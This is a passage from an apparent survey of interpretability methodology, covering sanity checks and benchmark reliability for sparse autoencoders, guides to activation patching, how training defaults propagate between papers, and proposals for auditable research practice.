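A frozen encoder still gets 0.64 on both probing and editing, which suggests that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will be useful by chance. A respectable score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions. The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current autoencoders do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised version presents the results more narrowly, as a criticism of the scores and explicitly not as a verdict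 on the method.

### Synthetic data with known features

The other half of the study is the synthetic test mentioned earlier, in which autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered few of the features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and the autoencoders had the right number of latents and L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders had this low recovery, 7% to 9%, when features differed widely in frequency.

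TopK recovered 43% at about the same explained variance. In a simpler setting, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. So the task was solvable, and the failure came from particular designs or their training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. They doubt this advantage carries over to language models, because the frozen baselines were also competitive with TopK on Gemma.

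The data are harsh in that active features interfere strongly with one another. If 20 features of equal strength are active, with random directions in 100 dimensions, the cross-talk on any one of them is typically about $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 45% of its own strength. The same estimate gives about 21% for *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* also includes correlated features and specific features that occur only alongside general ones.

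No design recovered the features perfectly there either. The best, Matryoshka, detected them with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labelled examples. Reconstruction again did not predict quality. Matryoshka had poor explained variance, while matching pursuit, a design that picks latents one after another, had the highest explained variance but poor latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that researchers need better autoencoders, since these fail even when every feature is a single direction.

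The two groups disagree about which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four autoencoders on this benchmark, TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK, but they ranked Matryoshka above both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The groups measured recovery differently and may have trained their autoencoders differently, so neither ranking is a reliable basis for choosing a design.

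### How reliable the scores are

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the scores themselves, using SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for autoencoders. Running it five times on one published autoencoder, with only the random seed changed, showed how far two single runs must differ before the difference is reliable:

| Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
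| One-latent probing, 113 datasets | 0.004 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 |
| One-latent probing, 5 datasets | 0.035 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version of probing, where their best baseline was 0.029 behind. They averaged three runs, which reduces noise, but the gap was still not statistically significant. A more precise test might have shown a clear difference.

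Small differences between training methods are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the other scores, a different variant scored best with each seed. If a researcher trains each variant only once, the top score may be due to the seed rather than the variant.

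Two scores in the suite failed outright, and Chanin advises against using either. Spurious correlation removal measures how much bias disappears from a classifier trained on biased data, for example with only male doctors, after ablating the latents for gender. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether classifiers for other categories still work after ablating the latents for one category. Both scores could fall as training went on. On synthetic data, a perfect autoencoder scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones.

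Sparse probing did best, with rank correlations of up to 0.87 with the true quality of the latents' directions. It was much worse at tracking whether latents fired at the right times, because the classifier can compensate for a latent that fires too often by setting its own threshold. Directions also stayed accurate at high L0 after firing had become less accurate, so probing is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than one that is too high.

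### Autoencoders on random transformers

Another control is to randomise the language model's weights and train the autoencoder as usual. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, interpretability scores were about as high for the random copies as for the trained originals. Explained variance was often similar. In a control where each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, interpretability scores fell almost to chance.

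Heap and colleagues point out that loss recovered doesn't help when judging sparse autoencoders trained on a model with random weights. Such a model predicts text so badly that replacing its activations barely changes its loss, which makes the denominator of the score close to zero.

The paper was first titled "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", and some readers compared it to a brain-imaging study that detected apparent activity in a dead salmon. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several people blamed the scoring. A random transformer still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn latents that fire on a single word, and "fires on this word" is about the easiest description to verify. One commenter found three examples from a random model in the paper's appendix, and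 all three were single-word latents.

The commenters also pointed to an older control. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-word latents and could make little sense of the rest.

Heap and colleagues' data support this explanation. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the latents there represent more abstract things. In the random models it was generally lower and did not grow. The new title fits these results better than the old one, because the experiment shows a weakness in the score but does not settle what autoencoders find in trained models. Reporting interpretability separately for latents that fire on one word and latents that fire on many would remove much of the problem.

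Some tests do distinguish trained autoencoders from random baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents in image models with human-labelled concepts, and its scores drop clearly for untrained autoencoders and random activations. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts clinical trial outcomes, checks whether the name given to each latent still fits on new data. Names still fit significantly more often for a trained autoencoder than for random directions. But a classifier built on the trained latents was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether a trial would be completed, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.9.

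### Do different runs find the same latents?

If latents are features of the model, training another autoencoder from a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose, whose study Chanin cites, found that only about 30% of latents were shared between such runs. Leask and colleagues reported 94%, but they used small dictionaries and counted a latent as shared if it had any close counterpart in the other run. Stricter studies pair the latents one to one.

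Two latents with similar directions may not be equivalent, because they may fire on different inputs. Li tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, by ablating a latent and, separately, its partner from another run. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the model's output differed by no more than half the size of the first (a relative squared error of at most 0.25). Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

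At the layer where the latents write, the squared error has a simple form:

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ measures how closely their firing patterns agree, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two latents with equal strength and a cosine similarity of 0.95 have an error of 0.20 if $\rho$ is 0.95 and 0.67 if $\rho$ is 0.7. Predictions of the outcome based on this error were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first test images, so an experimenter can use it to screen pairs without running the later layers.

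Li also paired trained latents with latents from autoencoders whose directions were random, and none of those pairs passed. This result was almost guaranteed, because for any $r$ the error can't fall to 0.25 unless $c\rho$ is at least 0.87, and a random direction will not be close enough to reach that value.

More data makes latents more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained four autoencoder designs on three language models with 5 million to 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents closely matched latents in the 500-million-token autoencoder after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. If two full runs share only about 30% of their latents, as in Paulo and Belrose's study, 29% may be near the maximum. The two studies used different models and matching rules, so checking this would require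 a second full run.

Most other scores changed little with the amount of data. Loss recovered and sparse probing were already close to their final values at 5 million tokens, and automated interpretability was sometimes higher with less data. Ghosh and colleagues use zero ablation as the baseline for loss recovered, which makes any remaining gap look small. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a more extreme case, in which reconstruction seemed to have converged after limited training but the similarity between runs was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

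Latents that change between runs aren't necessarily noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite work showing that these latents contribute little to reconstruction, and that the subspaces they lie in recur. The same seems to be true of dense latents. But someone who builds an argument on a single latent should check that it also appears in a second run.

### Interpretability and steering

People also want latents they can use, for example to steer a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three models and compared average interpretability with steering performance. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

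The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and absent or slightly negative at an L0 of 520 or more. Noise may partly explain the weak correlation, since each steering score is based on only five held-out instructions for each of 100 latents.

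Most latents steer badly, so the researchers repeated the comparison with selected ones. They measured how much amplifying each latent changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and kept the latents with large changes. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to around zero. Anyone who wants latents for steering should choose them by their effect on the output, because the clarity of a latent's label does little to predict how well it will steer.

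A latent that responds to only one concept may still affect several. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Most latents predicted just one of the four concepts, although each concept was usually spread over about ten latents. Steering with the best latent for one concept often changed the others as well. Interpretability and probing scores can't reveal such side effects, because they measure when a latent fires, not what it does to the model.

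## What the published guides recommend

Most of the written advice on activation patching is in four documents from 2023 and 2024, and Nanda wrote or co-wrote three of them. There doesn't seem to be an equivalent guide for sparse autoencoders. Experimenters instead take their settings from earlier studies, through appendices, informal updates and code.

### The patching guides

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* mainly describes a shortcut for estimating patches, but it also contains a lot of general advice. Nanda began the project at Anthropic, left it incomplete, and later tidied it up in personal time. An accompanying notebook applies the method to IOI.

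One piece of advice is to run each pair of IOI prompts both ways round, so that each name is the correct answer once. "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards it. If the model's preference for the right name is 3 apart from this bias, the measured logit difference is 2 when the answer is Mary and 4 when it is John. Averaging the two cancels the bias. Nanda also suggests using the shortcut only to search, then checking the highest-scoring components with real patches. A missed component is then worse than a false alarm, because this check removes false alarms but doesn't recover missed components.

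Most of Zhang and Nanda's research paper covers experiments on factual recall, IOI and three smaller tasks. The recommendations come in a discussion near the end. Some follow directly from the experiments, such as the advice against using probability as the metric. The argument for using logit difference relies partly on a thought experiment about a head that boosts every name.

Heimersheim and Nanda base their guide on their own experience. They shared an early version in July 2023 with trainees at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, and published the guide in 2024. Most of its examples are small invented circuits, and much of the advice is about how to organise the work:

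- Start with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream, then move to finer ones. Use path patching last, to test which components affect each other directly.
- Record every experiment as a row in one large table, with a column for each measure.
- Judge a circuit by its size as well as its score. They consider 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%.

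Path patching comes last because it shows whether a component has a direct connection to the output, which ordinary patching can't. Suppose that in one model, component A affects the output only through component B. In another, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A or B changes the output in both models, so the result doesn't show which model has the direct connection.

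They also mention causal scrubbing, a stricter test of a circuit that replaces activations inside the circuit as well as outside it. In their "Nobel Peace" example, an attention head is supposed to carry only the word "Nobel", so the experimenter can take the head's signal from a run on "Nobel" followed by a random word. If the model still answers "Prize", the head needs only "Nobel" from the original prompt.

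Miller and colleagues give the least specific advice. After showing how much a circuit's score depends on the test, they ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, and warn against judging a search method by a "true" circuit that someone found with a different ablation. Their code library, AutoCircuit, offers zero, mean and resample ablation.

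ARENA, a publicly available training course, has a chapter on interpreting transformers that includes exercises in activation patching. In their guide, Heimersheim and Nanda refer beginners to the course for an introduction and for the details of path patching.

The guides' main advice on each choice is as follows:

| Choice | Nanda | Zhang and Nanda | Heimersheim and Nanda | Miller and colleagues |
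|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Activations from a matched prompt | Swapped tokens, with noise as a fallback | Activations from another prompt, in preference to means or zeros | Whatever fits the task |
| Corrupted prompt | Change one detail and run each pair both ways | Try corrupting different tokens | Small changes to explore, varied ones to confirm | No general rule |
| Direction | Denoising gives stronger evidence | No advice | Both, for different questions | No preference |
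| Measure | Logit difference | Logit difference or KL divergence, not probability | Several, trusting logit difference most | No preference |
| Units | Estimate all patches, then check the top ones | Single layers before windows | Coarse, then fine, then paths | The same units that define the circuit |

### Where the patching guides disagree

The guides disagree mainly about what to replace an activation with. Two guides (Zhang and Nanda; Heimersheim and Nanda) each prefer a particular method, whereas Miller and colleagues think the choice has to depend on the task. For example, they recommend zero ablation for finding the components that make GPT-2 small end an IOI sentence with a name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in activations from another prompt in most situations, but this would miss those components if the other prompt were also an IOI sentence.

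The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Heimersheim and Nanda also tell readers to work out what each pair of prompts can and can't reveal. A reader who did so could patch from unrelated text that doesn't call for a name. Heimersheim and Nanda also provide a quick rule, which Miller and colleagues deliberately don't, so the two approaches differ more for readers who want one.

The guides also differ on patching direction. In 2023, Nanda considered evidence that an activation is sufficient to restore an answer much stronger than evidence that it merely matters. Heimersheim and Nanda later treated sufficiency and necessity as separate questions. The later view is better supported, because each direction misses one kind of logic gate.

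All three guides that recommend a measure favour the logit difference, but Nanda is an author of each, so their recommendations are not independent. They agree less on KL divergence. Zhang and Nanda call it reasonable for finding circuits, while Heimersheim and Nanda caution that it picks up changes unrelated to the task.

### Where advice on autoencoders is found

The nearest thing to a guide for sparse autoencoders is a web page by Sam Stevens that compares labs' training methods. Nearly everyone uses the Adam optimiser, but they disagree about its settings and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. Anthropic reduces the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training, OpenAI keeps it constant, and Google starts it low and raises it over the first 1,000 steps. Stevens raises it at the start and then lowers it for the rest of training. Stevens also follows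 Anthropic's advice to limit the size of the gradients, and reports no problems with it.

An older forum post, *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, ranks five parts of training a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model, from most to least important: dictionary size, resampling dead latents, lowering the learning rate and raising it again after each resampling, the learning rate itself, and shuffling the data. The author judged them only by L0 and loss recovered. After reading the post, at least one other developer added the learning rate schedule for resampling to their code.

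Anthropic has published much of its advice in short updates on its interpretability team's website. It asks readers of *Circuits Updates April 2024* (Anthropic, 2024) and the February update, *Circuits Updates* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2024), to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. The February update also includes a note on dead latents in very wide autoencoders.

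The April recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread gives $5\times10^{-5}$ as a reasonable learning rate and 200,000 as a reasonable number of steps. The decoder columns start at a length between 0.05 and 1, which the team admits to setting "in an unprincipled way".

Such advice can go out of date within months. In another update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team reports that several earlier improvements no longer helped after other changes to training. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues later published a recipe in *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques* as a starting point for outside groups, although they had not extensively tested every choice in it.

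That page also includes a correction. The first version gave the range for drawing the initial weights as $-1/n$ to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in the activation. The correct range is $-1/\sqrt{n}$ to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For Gemma 2 2B, where $n$ is 2,304, using the first version's range would make the initial weights 48 times too small.

Research papers also contain advice, usually in an appendix. Chanin's study of benchmark reliability ends with a table that summarizes each score for practitioners. In its appendix, *SAEBench* (2025) describes how the autoencoders it compares were trained. It explains that initializing the decoder as the transpose of the encoder was important for avoiding dead latents, and that rescaling the activations helps settings transfer between layers and models. But it lists the lengths of the warm-up periods in a table without giving reasons for them.

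### How defaults become rules

Two papers published a year apart show how far such numbers travel. Wang, Hu and colleagues, in October 2025, studied whether interpretable autoencoders are better for steering. Ghosh and colleagues, in October 2026, studied how much training data autoencoders need. Both papers use these settings:

- The learning rate rises over the first 1,000 steps.
- The sparsity penalty rises over the first 5,000 steps.
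- The learning rate starts to fall after 80% of training.
- The ReLU autoencoders use L1 penalties of 0.012, 0.015, 0.020, 0.030, 0.040 and 0.060.

Ghosh and colleagues cite as their sources SAEBench's configurations and dictionary_learning, a code library by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller. Karvonen is also the first author of SAEBench. A copy of the library's introduction on Ecosyste.ms links to a script that runs SAEBench on autoencoders trained with the library. A researcher can therefore train and score an autoencoder without choosing any of these numbers.

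SAEBench's appendix lists the first three settings. It specifies sparsity by six target L0 values, from 20 to 640, so the six penalties more likely come from the library's code.

Some of the settings are older than *SAEBench*. Lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training goes back at least to Anthropic's April 2024 update. The 1,000-step warm-up appears in *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. Conmy and Nanda co-wrote both papers, so the number may have come from *Gemma Scope*, although the warm-up there starts at a tenth of the full learning rate and the one in *SAEBench* starts at zero.

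The 5,000-step sparsity warm-up is harder to trace. It is probably meant to let latents learn something before the full penalty pushes them towards zero. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a tutorial for the SAELens library, sets the warm-up to 5% of training. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) uses SAELens with 5,000 warm-up steps out of 100,000, which is also 5%, and leaves every setting it doesn't list at the library's default.

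| Source | Batch size | Learning-rate warm-up | Sparsity warm-up | Tokens during sparsity warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | 4,096 | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 41 million |
| *SAEBench* | 2,048 | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10 million |
| Decode Research | 4,096 | None | 1,500 steps | 6 million |
| *Self-Ablating Transformers* | 4,096 | None | 5,000 steps | 20 million |

So "5,000 steps" can mean 10 million or 20 million tokens, and 2% or 5% of training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso depart further from these settings in their synthetic benchmark. They raise the L1 penalty over the first third of training and use no warm-up for their JumpReLU autoencoders. Learning rates also range from $1\times10^{-5}$ in *Self-Ablating Transformers* to $3\times10^{-4}$ in *SAEBench*.

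The wide range suggests that many values work well enough, at least on the scores people usually report. It also means that a default is weak evidence of the best value. Copying a default still makes a study easier to compare with others that use the same settings.

L1 penalties are riskier to copy than warm-up lengths, because their meaning depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose someone multiplies every activation by $s$. The latents and the reconstruction grow by the same factor, so the loss becomes

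$$s^2\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda s\|z\|_1$$

To keep the same balance between the two parts of the loss, the penalty must be $s$ times as large. Anthropic's April recipe scales activations to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, and *SAEBench* scales them to a length of about 1. If both use the loss above, a penalty of 0.06 on *SAEBench*'s scale corresponds to about 2.9 on Anthropic's for Gemma 2 2B.

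Even on the same scale, the same penalty may not give the expected L0. Wang, Hu and colleagues got L0 values from about 50 to 820 with the six penalties. Ghosh and colleagues trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the same dictionary size and number of tokens but different text, and their two weakest penalties gave L0 values of 1,290 and 914. At an L0 of 1,290, the average latent fires on about 8% of tokens, which is close to the usual threshold for a dense latent.

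### A proposal for living guidelines

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that researchers write and revise such advice together. It begins with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same kind of small network works. A third study found that both were partly right but impossible to compare because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues worry that hospitals or regulators could not tell which of two such studies to trust.

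Their proposal has three parts:

- A public platform would collect work that rarely becomes a paper, such as failed replications, small corrections and partial results. Much of this is now scattered across forum comments, Discord servers and social media.
- Researchers would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Anyone could propose a rule on its own page and others could argue for or against it with evidence, much as editors do on Wikipedia.
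- Software would track which claims depend on which assumptions. If a later study refuted an assumption, the platform would warn people who follow the claims that rely on it.

They praise ARENA and similar resources for teaching people how to run experiments, but point out that these don't give an outsider a systematic way to check a finished study. Their own rules are examples to start a discussion. Unlike the four patching guides, they cover both patching and autoencoders:

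| Problem | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Patching results change with the corrupted prompt | Use several sets of prompts and track how the results vary |
| Backup components hide an effect | Test several ablations and patterns of intervention |
| A latent misses cases because of absorption | Measure its recall, and use interventions to check for absorption |
| Latents differ between training runs | Check that several runs recover them |
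| Latents from a random model also get good labels | Compare with random models and test the latents causally |

Lan and colleagues also list ten steps for auditing a patching study. The auditor defines the behaviour, collects the code, prompts and random seeds, and checks that the corrupted prompts change the model's behaviour. The auditor then reproduces some of the results and repeats them with other measures, prompts and seeds. Finally, the auditor looks for negative or redundant components and writes down the study's limitations.

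In an invented example of such an audit, a hospital uses a model to flag descriptions of possible heart attacks as urgent, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible through a patching study. Their prompts are sound and their plots can be reproduced, but they measured only the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the supposedly important components have little effect or a negative one, which is possible only because the model also gives some probability to other answers. The auditors conclude that the hospital can't rely on the study until someone repeats it with a better measure.

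One model for the proposal is MIAME, a 2001 reporting standard in biology for experiments with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. MIAME specifies the minimum that researchers must report so that others can interpret, reproduce and compare their results. Miller and colleagues' recommendations are closer to this than the other patching guides are. Their six choices in testing a circuit, plus the measure and the number of prompts used to compute any mean, would already make a reasonable reporting list.

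Lan and colleagues go beyond reporting in their ten example steps, which include a preference for logit difference over probability. They want the eventual rules to cover only minimal requirements, and advise against trusting any audit system until people have tested it in practice. The platform has no user community yet, and they plan to gauge interest through surveys and workshops.

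## Where the guides fall short

A guide could replace an experienced colleague if it covered the important choices, its advice held in new settings, newcomers could tell when each piece applied, and people followed it. None of the patching guides is meant to do all of this. Heimersheim and Nanda hedge their recommendations with phrases like "in most situations" and "in our experience". But Lan and colleagues point out that studies by leading experts go through careful internal checks that most other researchers lack. For researchers without such checks, a guide may be the best advice available.

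### Tacit knowledge

Much of what a colleague knows but a guide omits is tacit knowledge, a term introduced by the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, defines it as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulas, diagrams or instructions.

An early example is the TEA laser, which the sociologist Harry Collins studied for *The TEA Set* (1974). People who worked only from written articles built devices that looked like lasers but produced no beam. The lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long lead has too much inductance. Collins explains in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that people who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor near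 the electrode, while people who had only a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long.

Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could write down but hasn't, perhaps to protect a secret or because they don't realise what the other person needs to hear.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is skill of the body, such as riding a bicycle.
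- Collective tacit knowledge is what people learn only by taking part in a community. Nobody can yet foresee how to turn it into explicit rules.

The capacitor lead is an example of relational knowledge. Collins's example of collective knowledge is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but it can't judge how much variation in the finished product is acceptable.

Patching depends little on somatic knowledge but heavily on relational knowledge. For example, patching one token position at a time works only if the two prompts split into the same number of tokens. Otherwise, the activation for one word replaces the activation for a different one. Heimersheim and Nanda don't mention this, although they suggest patching between an English prompt and its Italian translation, which often differ in length. Practitioners probably find the point too obvious to write down, though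 one sentence would be enough to explain it.

No guide derives a minimum score for deciding whether a circuit is good enough, so newcomers have to learn from other researchers what the field will accept. For example, the IOI circuit scored 87%, and later researchers adopted it as a standard example.

Relational knowledge can also be hard to pass on, because both sides may be unaware of which detail is missing. For about 20 years, a Moscow group reported quality factors for sapphire of up to $4\times10^8$, while nobody elsewhere measured more than about $5\times10^7$. A higher quality factor means that vibrations in the crystal die away more slowly. In June 1999, after the two groups had visited each other, a team in Glasgow passed $10^8$.

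The Glasgow team pumped out air for two and a half hours before every run until a visitor from Moscow showed them that half that time was enough for all but the final measurement. They also learned to keep adjusting the setup for days, and not to trust a value just because several runs in one morning agreed on it. A paper could have included all of this, but the team learned it by watching the visitor work.

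### Gaps in coverage

The patching guides cover most of the choices in an experiment but give less guidance on choosing a comparison for the result. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, don't suggest ablating a random set of components as a control.

Li and Subramani used such a control in their study of circuits for six tasks. For each circuit, they drew a random set with the same number and types of components from the rest of the model. Most circuits mattered more than their random counterparts. The circuits for Boolean logic did not matter much more than theirs, even though they contained largely the same heads and MLPs from prompt to prompt. Without the control, any drop in accuracy would have counted as evidence for the circuit.

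Guides from 2023 and 2024 also lack later findings, such as how often rounding errors corrupt small KL divergences. Readers can learn about these from a colleague who keeps up with the literature.

Some of what experienced researchers know is easy to write down. Lan and colleagues give tips on forming hypotheses, such as not expecting a model to prefer an elegant algorithm. They also advise looking for partial solutions, because a model can learn a subtask that improves its predictions only some of the time. For example, a model learning addition might add each pair of digits and ignore carrying. For random numbers, this gives the right tens digit 55% of the time, so training can reward it before the model has learned to carry.

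Coverage is thinner for sparse autoencoders. The published recipes concentrate on training settings like the learning rate, and much of the evidence on L0, absorption and hedging is scattered across research papers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, narrows this gap with practical recommendations for autoencoders, a framework for evaluating interpretability claims along five dimensions, and code notebooks that reproduce key findings. Working code can show details that a written description leaves out, such as how the tokens were aligned.

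### Advice in new settings

Advice that follows from logic or arithmetic should hold for new models, but advice based on measurements may not.

| Advice | Basis | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use probability to look for harmful components | A probability can't fall below zero | Yes, for any model with a softmax output |
| Patch in both directions | AND and OR gates respond differently | Yes |
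| Prefer swapped tokens to noise | Denoising experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters | Uncertain |
| Prefer means to zeros | Zero has no special meaning as an activation | It matters little where the means are near zero |
| Expect a backup to replace about 0.7 of what a component contributed | One 7-billion-parameter model | No, the fraction varies even between tasks |

Zhang and Nanda tested noise only by denoising. Patching in the other direction puts the noisy activations into an otherwise normal run. The problem may be better or worse there, but we can't tell which from their experiments.

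Most of the advice assumes a one-token answer, so it is little help with a model that writes out its reasoning first. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts that produced it. General advice based on such results may therefore not apply to other kinds of prompts.

### Knowing when the advice applies

Applying even correct advice takes judgement. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens whenever suitable replacements exist, but the experimenter has to check that a replacement has the same number of tokens, changes only the intended property and leads the model to a different answer. Heimersheim and Nanda tell readers to consider every degree of freedom in a task, which helps only if the reader can list them. In an IOI sentence, a newcomer may notice the two names but not that swapping which name repeats also changes the position of the right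 answer.

Readers also have to recognise mistakes in the guides. In their entry on OR gates, Heimersheim and Nanda write that denoising finds only one component of the gate, then recommend denoising in the next sentence because it finds all of them. The first "denoising" should be "noising", and their forum version has the same wording. A practised reader will correct the word easily. A beginner can also work it out, since an OR gate stays on when only one of its inputs goes off, but may instead conclude that they have misunderstood the difference between the two methods.

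A larger difficulty is that flawed patching and autoencoder experiments can look successful. A patching experiment with a poorly chosen measure can still produce a plot with clear peaks, and an autoencoder trained on a model with random weights can still have latents with convincing labels. A newcomer who applies a rule in the wrong place may never notice the mistake. By contrast, someone who builds a TEA laser badly finds out when no beam appears, and in the sapphire experiments, nearly all the likely mistakes made the reading too low.

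Newcomers could get some of the missing feedback by practicing on models with known circuits, such as InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly synthetic transformers that Lan and colleagues mention. Experimenters could also use these models to test directly whether guides can replace colleagues. One group of newcomers would learn from a guide and another from a mentor, and the experimenters would compare how well each group recovered the known circuits. Lan and colleagues cite no such comparison, so their case for written guidelines rests on indirect evidence.

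### What recent papers do

When Zhang and Nanda began their study, they found little consensus on how to patch. Li and Janson still described a lack of consensus in 2024, citing Heimersheim and Nanda's guide. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues described the field's standards as still evolving.

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 show how varied the choices remain:

| Study | Choice | Reason or check |
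|---|---|---|
| *Thinking Sparks!* | Zero ablation | The question was whether the model can do without a head altogether |
| *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* | The right answer's logit | Three measures gave similar results |
| *Ablate and Rescue* | KL divergence | The model rarely recalled the facts |
| *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* | Differences in logits or probabilities | KL divergence sometimes became infinite |
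| Li and Subramani | Zero ablation and accuracy | They repeated the tests with mean ablation |
| Opiełka and colleagues | Average activations from clean prompts, and probability | None where they define the score |

Li and Subramani knew the alternatives to zero ablation, since they cite Zhang and Nanda as well as Li and Janson when they introduce it. Their use of zero ablation and accuracy goes against the usual advice, but their conclusions held up with mean ablation, and accuracy is a suitable metric for a finished circuit. Researchers can therefore ignore a guide's preferences and still be careful.

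The last study in the table, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), is harder to defend on this point. It examined how models represent relations such as "opposite of". The clean prompts contain pairs like "hot → cold", and the corrupted prompts contain mismatched pairs. The researchers put each head's average clean activation into the corrupted run and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged the increase over prompts in three formats, including multiple choice.

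They then ranked the heads by this score and, separately, by how similar each head's outputs were for the same relation in different formats. In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the two top-20 lists shared at most four heads. They concluded that the heads that drive the model's answers mostly differ from those that represent the relation independently of format.

On a single prompt, probability and log probability rank heads the same way, because one always rises with the other. Their averages over several prompts can rank heads differently, for example when the right answer has a probability of 0.30 on one prompt and 0.001 on another.

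| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average gain in probability | Average gain in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 to 0.50 | No change | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Head B | No change | 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.96 |

Head A ranks first by probability and head B by log probability. Opiełka and colleagues also report that most heads scored close to zero, which tends to happen with a measure that compresses small effects. The two lists overlap so little that the main conclusion may well hold under a different measure. Patching between formats gave the same heads, but this doesn't test the choice of measure.

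These six studies aren't a random sample, and studies that explain their choices are easier to notice, so they can't show how often researchers follow the guides. But they do show that researchers can publish without following them.

### Errors in finished work

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used an AI system called MechEvalAgent to check finished interpretability research. The system reads the report, runs the code and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the results can be reproduced and whether they extend to new models or data.

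They tested it on 30 pieces of research. AI agents produced 20 of these, half replications of known results and half answers to open questions, and people wrote the other ten. Three of the paper's authors were the human reviewers, with one reviewer per piece.

| Who found the issue | Number |
|---|---|
| Both | 67 |
| Only MechEvalAgent | 51 |
| Only the human reviewer | 20 |

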